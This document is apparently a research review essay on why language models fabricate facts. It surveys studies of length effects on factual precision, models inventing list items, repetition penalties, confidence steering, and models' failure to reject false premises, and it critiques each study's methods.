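| Model | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where both separate answers were right | Wrong choices when given both biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 61% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 55% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 58% | 0% |

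More than half of each model's errors concerned facts it could state when asked directly. More reasoning greatly reduced the error rates of Claude and DeepSeek, to 6.2% and 10.6%, but made little difference to the other two. Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

Kim and colleagues would class many of these errors as semantic illusions, since the model gets the facts right when asked in another way. The errors are also hard to detect by looking for inconsistency in the model's answers. When Hu and colleagues gave the questions to Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.53 at identifying the wrong answers, barely better than chance.

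Hu and colleagues propose that a common association from training, which they call a shortcut, can outweigh the deciding fact. In their model, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how much more often the shortcut appears in the training text than the correct association does. But the proof assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They had no access to the training text, so as a rough check they used fame, with measures such as visits to a scientist's Wikipedia page. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. They suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular fact, not a preference for famous names.

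This is limited evidence about fabrication, because the models had to choose between two real people and could not decline, and Hu and colleagues place open-ended fabrication outside the scope of their study. The study does show that knowledge is not simply present or absent, since a model could judge correctly that it knew the relevant facts and still give the wrong answer. Pressure to be informative cannot explain why the biographies removed nearly all the errors, because the models had to name one scientist with or without them.

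### Changing only the model's confidence

Suppose an experimenter keeps the question the same and changes only the model's confidence, or how familiar a name seems to it. On the misjudged-knowledge view, greater confidence should make the model answer more often, even if it has learned nothing new, and some of the extra answers will be fabrications. The change should have no effect on a model that is strictly indifferent to truth. A model that has learned from training that errors are not penalized should answer at any level of confidence, while one that expects a penalty should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold.

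The informativeness view also predicts a confidence threshold. The model that was 30% sure of the year, and gave the decade when the penalty for an error was 1, would switch to the year once its confidence in the year passed about 33%. A small artificial boost to that confidence would therefore make it name a year it didn't know, as the misjudged-knowledge view predicts.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) comes closest to this experiment. It compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B on questions where the model was more and less confident, then added the difference to its activity on 500 new multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest towards high confidence.

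That is hard to reconcile with strict indifference. But the experiment defined confidence as the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the intervention may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain directly. The experiments on known and unknown names are less open to this objection because they changed signals that respond to names. They still can't separate misjudged knowledge from pressure to be informative, because every question asked for a specific fact and so the demand for information never varied.

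## Whether longer answers contain more fabrication, and why

Asking for answers of different lengths varies the demand for information without changing the question. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for biographies of the 183 people on Min and colleagues' list and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Only the requested length changed, from about 100 words to about 500.

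They split each answer into atomic facts and looked for each fact on a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support it, they ran a Google search, and a fact that failed both checks counted as an error. Three people checked 786 facts by hand. The automatic procedure matched their majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 70% for FActScore, which consults only one Wikipedia page.

Factual precision fell as answers got longer. In the biographies, it fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

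These averages understate the decline, because a 500-word biography also covers what a 100-word one would have said. Suppose that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and that the short answer's claims recur in the long one. The precision of the added 400 words is then

(5 × 90.5% − 94.5%) / 4 = 89.5%

So 10.5% of the added claims are wrong, almost twice the 5.5% error rate in the first 100 words. If a 100-word biography makes 20 claims, about one is wrong, and asking for 500 words adds about 72 true claims and 8 false ones. For the other subjects, the same calculation gives error rates of 3.4% for the added claims and 1.9% for the first 100 words.

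Part of the decline could come from how the claims are checked. Obscure facts are harder to confirm with one search, and longer answers probably contain more of them, so the checking procedure may reject more true claims in long answers than in short ones.

### Three possible causes

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies:

- Error propagation: one mistake leads the model into others.
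- Long context: accuracy suffers as the model has more of its own text to take into account.
- Facts exhaustion: the model gives its most reliable facts first and has to use less certain ones as the answer grows.

To look for error propagation, they marked each supported claim 0 and each unsupported one 1, then measured how strongly each mark correlated with later ones. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero beyond that. If one claim in ten is wrong overall, a correlation of 0.1 means the chance of an error is about 19% straight after another error and 9% after a correct claim. But neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, which could explain the link, and an effect that fades after one claim can't cause a decline over hundreds of words.

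The researchers also falsified details in the first sentence of biographies GPT-4o had written, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model write the rest again.

| Factual precision | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified opening | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

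The planted errors hardly affected the text that followed, but little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. An invented profession or nationality would be a harder test, because the model would have to either contradict it or build on it.

To test whether a long context makes answers less accurate, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two parts. The first covered the person's early or personal life in 100 to 500 words, and the second covered the career in 200 words. The career section's precision stayed between 92.3% and 92.8% as the first part grew.

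The remaining explanation was exhaustion. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two answers with 200 words on each topic, in opposite orders. Each topic therefore got 400 words in both conditions, but in the second the model never had to write more than 200 words on one topic at a time, and it could use the same facts in both answers. Precision was 86.0% in the first condition and 88.3% in the second. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. The gain was between 2.25 and 2.86 percentage points for every pair of topics.

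Zhao and colleagues conclude that exhaustion is the main cause of the decline. Their tests support this explanation better than either alternative, but they studied only one model and, as they acknowledge, inferred what it knew from what it wrote.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples fits their explanation poorly. The model's 200-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, says he was appointed chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Zhao and colleagues cite this as a false detail that the model added to fill the space. But the 100-word biography had already dated the same appointment to February 2010, so the model had not run out of facts about it and simply gave a different date in the longer answer. Claims in a short answer therefore don't always recur in a long one, and the figure of 89.5% is only approximate.

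### Why the model keeps going

Running out of facts explains why a model's later claims are less reliable, but not why it makes them. A writer with no facts left could stop early, admit it, or fill the space with generalities. GPT-4o used some generalities, praising Kakru's commitment to justice at both lengths, but it also kept adding specific claims. A request for 500 words encourages a model to add such claims rather than stop, much as a request for ten examples does when only six exist. The length request is therefore a pressure to be informative, and the experiment shows that increasing it produces more false claims about the same people.

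The other explanations also fit the result. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors about facts that appear rarely in the training text, and a model that starts with the best-known facts will reach the rare ones later. Even a model indifferent to truth could show the same decline, because the most common statements about a person also tend to be true. Measuring the model's confidence in the added claims would help separate the explanations, but Zhao and colleagues did not do this.

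### When the question fixes the facts

When a model writes an open-ended biography, it selects which facts to include. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used set questions to specify the facts instead. They wrote five questions on each of 600 topics and put them to 16 small models (1 to 12 billion parameters), both one at a time and combined into a single request. All but the two smallest models were more accurate when the questions were asked separately. In the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth.

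Running out of known facts can't explain the gap between single and combined questions, because the model needed the same facts for both. Some models evidently fail in a long answer to produce facts they can produce in a short one, as GPT-4o may have done with Kakru's appointment.

The fall in accuracy from the first fact to the fifth is weaker evidence, because the first questions seem to have been easier than the rest. The models averaged 51.3% on the first fact even in combined answers, while most of them got between 30% and 50% of the single questions right.

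Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that errors tended to cluster. Accuracy was 45% after no errors and 24% after three in a row. They interpret this as earlier errors causing later ones, but half of their topics came from Wikipedia's least-visited pages. A model that gets three facts in a row wrong about an obscure topic probably knows little about it and would have got the fourth wrong anyway.

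Only an intervention can rule that out. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports one on a very different task, in which the model converts a long DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. Each correct letter depends only on the corresponding letter in the prompt, so the experimenters could change the model's earlier output without changing the right answer for the next letter. The model made more errors after they introduced errors and fewer after they corrected them. Length also reduced accuracy on its own, but 95% of that effect appeared within the first 67 letters.

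So errors can propagate, and length itself can reduce accuracy, even though Zhao and colleagues found little sign of either. The results may differ because the tasks do. A model converting DNA has to keep its place in a long, monotonous sequence, and a faulty stretch of output gives it a faulty pattern to continue. It can't run out of facts because the task doesn't require it to recall any. Amit and colleagues also altered varying amounts of the earlier output, whereas Zhao and colleagues altered one sentence.

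### Correlations between length and error

Many other studies compare answers that happen to differ in length. Their results are harder to interpret, for two reasons.

First, each extra claim is another chance for an error, so a study that labels whole answers as hallucinated or not will find more hallucination in long answers even if their factual precision is no lower.

The second is that uncertainty can cause both length and error. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, described this in models that developers have since replaced. They asked 14 models questions and told them to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could. Every correct answer was at most three words long, so any longer reply counted as verbose. GPT-4 gave verbose replies 50.4% of the time. On questions about research papers, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in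 the reply was up to 27.6 percentage points lower for verbose replies than for concise ones. This measure doesn't penalise extra words, so the verbose replies had more chances to include the right ones but still did worse.

The models were also less certain when they were verbose, as measured by the probabilities they assigned to their words or by how much their answers varied. Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour verbosity compensation and compare it to people's hesitation when they are unsure. If they are right, the extra words result from the model's uncertainty, and cutting them would not make the answer correct.

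The extra words often added little information. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, one model replied "It is very large". This reply is longer and much vaguer than the right answer, but it is not a fabrication. Another model, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit when the answer was bunny costumes, which gave it three chances to be right. A model that simply favoured specific, new claims would give neither reply, so studies of verbosity are weak evidence about pressure to be informative.

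*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how well answer length alone predicts errors in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered short factual questions, with ten answers sampled per question. The average length of the answers separated right from wrong with scores of 0.72 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of the answers, scored 0.77 and 0.73. However, the study counts refusals as hallucinations. A polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date, so some of the link between length and error may come from models that declined to answer.

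Scoring methods can also create a link between length and error. Many studies mark an answer wrong if it shares too little wording with a reference answer, and answers of more than 100 tokens nearly always fail this test, even when they are accurate. One study showed this by repeating sentences within the models' answers. On one set of questions, the repetition raised the apparent success of hallucination detection from 0.85 to 0.96, although the answers contained the same facts.

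The strongest correlation comes from medicine. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six models 856 chest X-rays and asked for a description, a yes-or-no answer about one finding, and a list of possible diagnoses. Replies with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for replies without them. Length predicted hallucination with a score of 0.78 overall and up to 0.91 for a single model. Wang and Li suggest using character count to decide which reports a person should review.

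Much of the link between length and hallucination comes from the type of request. The models hallucinated in at least 96% of their diagnoses, which were long, and in 21% to 65% of their yes-or-no answers, which were short. These figures exclude BiomedCLIP, which matches images to a fixed list of findings instead of writing text. Within the yes-or-no answers, length did not predict hallucination (score of 0.45).

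The score was still 0.79 within the diagnoses, but this is misleading because it mostly reflects the difference between BiomedCLIP and the other models. BiomedCLIP's replies averaged only 128 characters, and Wang and Li's figures imply that it produced about two-thirds of the diagnoses without hallucinations. Wang and Li also count omitted findings as hallucinations, and pressure to be informative doesn't explain omissions.

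### Longer answers with fewer errors

Some results point the other way. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) tested a hallucination detector on long answers to questions from LongFact, which call for detailed replies. To control the length, they added an instruction to write about 180 words covering three numbered aspects of the subject, with four to five sentences on each. The share of answers judged to be hallucinated fell from 83.6% to 12.3% for Mistral-Nemo 12B and from 72.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. It barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B, a base model that was largely unable to follow the instruction, going from 92.9% to 90.4%.

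When asked for about 750 words covering ten aspects, the two assistants gave answers roughly four times as long, and the shares fell again, to 7.0% and 3.6%. This drop is striking because labelling whole answers should make long ones look worse.

The result may reflect how the answers were labeled more than how accurate they were. GPT-5 mini judged each answer using only its own knowledge. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, about 97% of GPT-4o's claims about subjects other than people were correct at 500 words. At that rate, an answer with 100 claims would be free of errors only about 5% of the time. Two less capable models are unlikely to have written error-free 750-word answers more than 90% of the time, so the judge was probably deciding whether each answer was broadly right.

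The structure of the answers may explain the rest. Three aspects in 180 words is 60 words per aspect, and ten aspects in 750 words is 75, so the model hardly had to go deeper into any one aspect even though the total length quadrupled. Zhao and colleagues found that a model is more precise when it can divide the same number of words between two topics than when it has to keep writing about one. Explanatory sentences also add length without requiring a new name or date. Fujikawa and Sato likewise suggest that their instruction may have changed which factual claims the models made, though they didn't test this.

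If this is right, fabrication depends less on the number of words than on how many separate facts the model must give about one subject, relative to how many it has learned. This would also explain why GPT-4o's precision fell more with length on biographies, many of them of little-known people, than on topics such as the Hendra virus.

A model that can look things up can draw on many more facts. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models tools for searching the web and case law and asked them 413 legal questions. Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of about 0.7). GPT-5.4-mini wrote the shortest answers, at about 350 words, and was the least accurate.

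Drozdov and colleagues attribute this correlation to the models' ability, not to length itself. GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with about 2,320, and the lawyers' own model answers averaged 536. Much of the models' extra text was headings, background and explanations of undisputed points. The scoring also favours thorough answers. An answer passes only if its citations are valid and it meets every requirement, of which there are about nine on average, but an additional false statement doesn't affect the result unless it breaks one of those rules. The correlation therefore doesn't show that any of these models would become more accurate by writing more.

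Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extracted the important facts about each subject from retrieved documents. They then measured each answer's recall, the share of those facts it included, and its precision, the share of its claims that the documents supported. Among six models, they saw a trade-off between the two only in the very long answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On LongFact, it made about 8 claims for every reference fact, with a recall of 44% and a precision of 29%. GPT-4o-mini made about 5 claims per fact and had almost the same recall, 43%, with a precision of 39%. Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini made about 38, but the documents supported only about two more of Gemini's claims than of GPT-4o-mini's.

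These precision figures are not comparable with Zhao and colleagues'. In biographies, none of the six models scored above 15%, because a claim counted as supported only if the retrieved documents backed it up. A long answer can therefore lose precision by including true facts that aren't in the documents. Jafari and colleagues also compared different models instead of asking one model for different lengths, so GPT-4o-mini's better balance may reflect better knowledge or better selection. Its result shows that a model can cover the important facts without writing the most, but GPT-4o-mini might still have become less precise if asked for twice as many words.

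## Whether models invent in order not to repeat themselves

A model asked for more items than exist can stop, repeat an item, or invent one. If models fabricate to say something new, they should tend to invent rather than repeat. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, counted how often models did each. One of their prompts was "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1. Only five colours are right, so a model that fills the list must repeat or invent 20 times.

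### Stop, repeat or invent

Ivgi and colleagues used four sets of prompts:

- 95 list questions about common knowledge, each with far fewer than 25 answers
- 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia, such as which manga Ryoichi Ikegami drew
- versions of the Wikipedia questions with made-up subjects, such as the manga artist "Haru Tanemura", so that no answer is right
- requests for biographies of 125 people, from the famous to the very obscure

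They labelled the first appearance of each answer correct or invented, and any later appearance repeated.

For their main comparison, Ivgi and colleagues used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same way, so they differ mainly in size. The team also tested OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, along with versions of these models trained to follow instructions. They mostly used greedy decoding, in which the model always adds the most likely next token.

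Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, repeated less and invented more. This also happened when the prompt didn't mention the number 25, with repeats falling from 16.4 per list in smaller models to 9.7 in larger ones and invented answers rising from 2.9 to 6.2. The larger models still repeated more often than they invented.

Longer training had a similar effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself early in training, and later gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction training also reduced repetition and increased invention in most models. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which gave fewer answers of every kind after instruction training because it often stopped early or changed the subject. However, a slightly larger share of the answers it did give were invented.

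On made-up subjects, invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and no model declined to answer. The lower rate does not mean the smaller models were more honest, because these subjects have no right answers, so the first title a model gives is already invented and repeating it restates a falsehood. If the percentages refer to the 25 places on the list, the smaller models invented about four different titles each and the larger ones seven or eight.

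Ivgi and colleagues also tried to show the base models how to stop by putting three short lists before each question. One list named the two moons of Mars and then moved on to a new subject. Pythia and OLMo still invented more than seven answers per list on average. Llama 2 and Llama 3 changed the subject much more often, though the share of invented answers still grew with model size. When the researchers told the instruction-trained models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all invented more than before.

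### The order within a list

Within a single list, models usually give correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. When asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model named the eight planets, followed by Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It then repeated the last four names to fill the other 12 places.

Ivgi and colleagues compared the order of answers with random shuffles and found a clear difference for all 14 base models they analysed. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a repeat, because an answer can only count as one after it has appeared once. But the definition doesn't explain why correct answers come before invented ones. This order matches Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that models writing long biographies seem to use their most reliable facts first.

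The planet example also shows how repeating correct answers can hide the share of different answers that are wrong. Invented answers fill 5 of the 25 places (20%) but make up 5 of the 13 different answers (38%). *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about an abstract text generator, which can keep its error rate low by repeating correct statements more often than wrong ones.

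Astronomers once counted all five wrong answers as planets, so the model had some basis for giving them. Ivgi and colleagues' count of invented answers therefore includes some errors that are not fabrications in the strict sense.

### A norm or a skill

Larger models might invent more because they have learned not to repeat themselves, or because they have become better at generating plausible items. An example with invented numbers shows why the lists alone can't tell us which explanation is right. Suppose a model has named all five Olympic colours and must now add something. The table gives the probabilities of its most likely repeat and its most likely new colour. The remaining probability is spread thinly over other continuations.

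| Model | Repeat | New colour | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 5% | Repeat |
| Larger model, better at finding plausible colours | 20% | 30% | Invention |
| Larger model, more averse to repetition | 2% | 5% | Invention |

Both larger models invent a colour, but only the last has become more averse to repetition. To tell these two models apart, an experimenter would have to measure the probabilities of repeating and inventing separately, but Ivgi and colleagues report only the answers.

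Skill can't be the whole explanation, however. When listing the colors of the Olympic rings, a model that chose items only for their plausibility would repeat "blue" rather than add "purple", because "blue" is the better answer. So models that invent items must have learned that the items in a list should differ, which is a form of non-redundancy. But a model could learn this from the form of lists alone, without learning the broader norm of telling the listener something new.

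The planets list suggests that this expectation is fairly weak. The model could have named other bodies, such as Eris, but it repeated Vesta and Ceres. It seems to have avoided repeats only while it could easily produce plausible new items.

Models also tend to copy, which works against the expectation that items should differ. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models that send commands to software. The record of a failed command made the models more likely to send it again, raising its probability among four candidate commands from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that 83% of the increase came simply from having the command in the text. The effect was weaker in larger models, though the largest had only 1.7 billion parameters. If copying keeps weakening with size, larger models would repeat less even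 without a stronger norm against repetition or greater skill.

Some models avoid repetition even when no facts are involved. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), models asked to flip 20 imaginary coins switched between heads and tails too often and produced even fewer long runs than people do. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) also found that GPT-3.5 avoids long runs, while earlier versions of GPT-3 could not produce random-looking sequences.

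This looks like a learned aversion to repetition, but it doesn't make the output more informative. GPT-4 often alternated strictly between heads and tails, which is as predictable as all heads. People expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, so the models may just have learned what people think chance looks like.

### Novelty imposed from outside

The software that runs a model can also discourage repetition without changing what the model has learned. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that always seeking the most likely text leads to repetition and generic language. Choosing at random from all the tokens avoids this but sometimes selects very unlikely ones. In one example, it produced "umidauda", apparently a nonexistent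 bird species. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which chooses at random from only the most likely tokens, using just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a set total, such as 90%.

Ivgi and colleagues tested nucleus sampling and temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. With more randomness, the models repeated themselves less but invented more, and they also gave fewer correct answers. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always chooses it, while random sampling chooses a different token almost half the time.

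A model can repeat itself less without becoming much less accurate. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) tested a version of nucleus sampling that becomes less random as a sentence goes on and resets at the start of the next. With one choice of settings, this method improved the repetition score 4.6-fold over greedy decoding while staying about as accurate.

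Repetition penalties are more direct. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the software lowers the score of any token that has already appeared:

new score = score / θ if the score is positive, or score × θ if it is negative

The penalty θ is usually between 1.1 and 1.3. OpenAI's API offers a different version, which subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score if the token has already appeared, and a further amount for each appearance.

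Suppose that after a model has listed the five Olympic colours, "blue" scores 4.0 and "purple" 3.6. Greedy decoding picks the higher score and repeats "blue". A repetition penalty of 1.2 cuts the score for "blue" to 3.3, so the software picks "purple" instead. The penalty has replaced a harmless repetition with a false claim, although the model's information about the Olympics hasn't changed.

Discouraging repeated wording is a crude way to push a model to be informative, and some developers have used it for that purpose. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), a survey, explains that blocking phrases from earlier turns can make a chatbot's replies more informative. But the software compares only words, so it allows the same fact in new words and can penalise a name that a true sentence needs to repeat.

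Ivgi and colleagues did not test repetition penalties. The closest evidence comes from models that describe videos. In *VideoSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a repetition penalty of 1.3 cut the share of one model's descriptions with repeated phrases from 61% to 10%. The descriptions didn't get shorter, but an automatic score of how well they matched the videos fell by 5.5%. So the model replaced its repetitions with text that fitted the video less closely. Cao and colleagues didn't check how much of the new text was false.

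### Newer models

Ivgi and colleagues tested Pythia, OLMo and early Llama models, which are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models still repeat themselves. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes extreme cases in which models including DeepSeek and GPT-OSS wrote a reason to stop and then kept looping. Repetition and fabrication can also occur together. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), the reasoning model DeepMath-Zero kept repeating a false sentence in 17.8% of its hallucinated responses to SimpleQA questions.

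In the closest recent experiment, *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models to extract lists from real documents, such as all the requests in an email, and set a minimum number of entries. One email contained a single request, but the format required at least three entries. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, another sentence from the email, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

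The minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4% when the documents contained too few items to meet it, but had no such effect when they contained enough. A maximum of the same size barely changed the share, so the models were not simply reacting to a number in the prompt.

About 63% of the extra entries were real text from the document that didn't answer the question, and about 30% were invented, or 23% after a correction based on hand-checked entries. The invented share was about the same without a minimum, so the minimum led to more padding of both kinds but didn't favour invention. Barali and Paudel also ran models on hosted services, most of them much larger, and only 5.6% of those models' extra entries were invented. So larger models don't necessarily invent more when they have other text to use. The study doesn't show whether models were more likely to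 pad than to repeat entries, because Barali and Paudel left repeated entries out of their counts.

Also telling the models that a shorter list was acceptable reduced the share of over-long lists to 31.0%, slightly below the level with no minimum, but the models then missed more of the real items. When the software forced the models to reach the minimum, 90.1% of lists had too many entries. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this to 51.0%.

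Qwen3.5-9B apparently padded lists even after detecting that there were too few items, so a misjudgment of what it knew doesn't explain the padding well. When the prompt set a minimum number of items, the share of its lists that were too long was under 50% without reasoning and over 80% with it. A search for set phrases found that the reasoning had mentioned the shortage in nearly nine out of ten of the latter cases.

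A required answer can lead to invention even when there is nothing to repeat. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed GPT-5.5 a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies and asked about the mood of the replies. When the model answered in ordinary prose, it said there was no reply data 98% of the time. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the mood, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. Avoiding repetition can't be the cause, because the form asked for only one answer. Barali and Paudel point out that when Usman instead asked for a list with a minimum length, GPT-5.5 invented entries in only 3 of 20 trials.

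## Short answers, false premises and missing details

A form field holds only a word or two, so length cannot explain why GPT-5.5 invented a mood for replies it had never seen. In the *Phare* benchmark (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%, when told to answer briefly. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found more errors in GPT-4o's biographies when they asked for longer ones.

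### The Phare benchmark

The AI testing company Giskard created Phare. Its 876 misinformation questions, in English, French and Spanish, draw on satirical websites such as The Onion and ironic forum posts. One question is which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. In a sample answer, a model names Italy, cites Le Monde, and describes a confidential agreement called the "Colère" plan.

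For about half the questions, the models got a neutral instruction, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", or none. For the rest, they got an instruction to answer briefly, concisely or "in a few words". Three of the 17 models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also judged all the answers, including their own, by majority vote.

The judges' instructions covered two kinds of question. Some questions assume something made up, such as the election of a dog as US president. A model fails these if it accepts the premise and passes if it says it knows of no such event. Other questions are sensible but had a joke answer in the source, such as yoga as the second leading cause of death in the United States. A model fails these only if it repeats the joke, so a different invented answer passes. The score therefore misses some fabrications and counts as fabrication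 some satire that may have been in the model's training data.

The table groups the models by p-value, which is lower when chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between brief and neutral instructions.

| Corrected p-value | Models |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version), GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
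| Above 0.05 (not significant) | DeepSeek V3 (original), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Max |

Each model answered about 446 questions with an instruction to be brief and 430 with a neutral one. These add up to 876, so each question apparently came with only one kind of instruction. The questions with the brief instruction might have been harder, but then the six models in the last row would probably have done worse on them too.

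All these models are now old. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes a second round that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that reason before answering were better at rejecting false claims when a user stated them openly, but no better when the user assumed them in a question. The paper doesn't report a new comparison between instructions to be brief and neutral instructions, so it is unclear whether asking for brevity still has this effect.

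### Few words and one required item

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) suggests that brevity causes errors because a good rebuttal takes more words than an answer. A model told to be concise must then choose between a short false answer and a rejection that might seem unhelpful.

Suppose a user writes, "Briefly tell me why Japan won WWII." A model could reply in at least three ways:

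- "Naval strength and control of Pacific resources." (7 words)
- "Japan didn't win. It surrendered in 1945." (7 words)
- "Japan didn't win. It surrendered in August 1945, after the atomic bombings and the Soviet declaration of war. You may be thinking of its rapid victories in 1941 and 1942, which owed much to surprise and naval air power." (39 words)

A plain correction is as short as a false answer, so lack of space doesn't force the model to say something false. But a short reply has no room to both correct the user and explain something, so the model has to choose between a false answer that gives a reason and a correction that gives none.

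The plain correction is also informative. In Stalnaker's terms, the user takes Japan's victory for granted, and the correction removes it from what the user and the model both accept. A preference for specific, new claims would not by itself lead a model to choose the invented reason over the correction. The correction's only disadvantage is that it doesn't supply what the user asked for.

Pressure to supply a requested item is different from pressure to supply many words. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 500 words about a judge, it had to write a lot but could choose which facts to include. A short question about an invented event needs only a few words in reply, but they have to include one particular detail. An instruction to be brief reduces the number of claims a model might get wrong, but it can also increase the pressure to supply the requested item, because it leaves little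 room for anything else. In a biography, the reduction in claims should matter more, since the model knows some true facts and can stop after them. If the question has a false premise, stopping early doesn't help because the requested item doesn't exist.

Brevity may also leave a model less opportunity to notice the mistake. Phare's first round covered only models without a separate reasoning stage, so any working had to appear in the reply, and a short reply left little room for it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B from 36.5% to 55.2%, and that of GPT-OSS 20B from 15.5% to 29.6%, on false claims that the question presupposed most strongly. If the lack of room to reason explains Phare's result, instructions to be brief should do less harm to models that reason before they reply.

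### Whether models notice the false premise

Models often miss false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. When asked directly whether a false premise was sound, even the best models usually answered yes. Qwen2.5-7B's average score for soundness was 0.93 on the sound questions and 0.84 on those with false premises. Misjudging the premise is enough to explain many of these answers.

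It doesn't explain the results in *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 300 false claims, first alone and then inside an ordinary work task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims alone but only 10.0% within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most resistant, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%.

The tasks specified an output and discouraged unsolicited comments, so some models may have been following instructions. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of a task for each claim and apparently stopped once one worked, which would make the drop larger than it would be with a single request. And a model that passes on a user's mistake hasn't necessarily invented anything. Still, the models evidently had the knowledge to correct claims they let stand.

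Chen, Lin and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-9B assigned about equally low probabilities to the false words in both settings, which they interpret as a sign that it registered the error each time. That is weak evidence by itself, because a true but unusual claim can also be improbable. A stronger result was that changing the model's internal activity in the direction that separated corrections from compliance raised its correction rate inside tasks from 0% to 58.2%.

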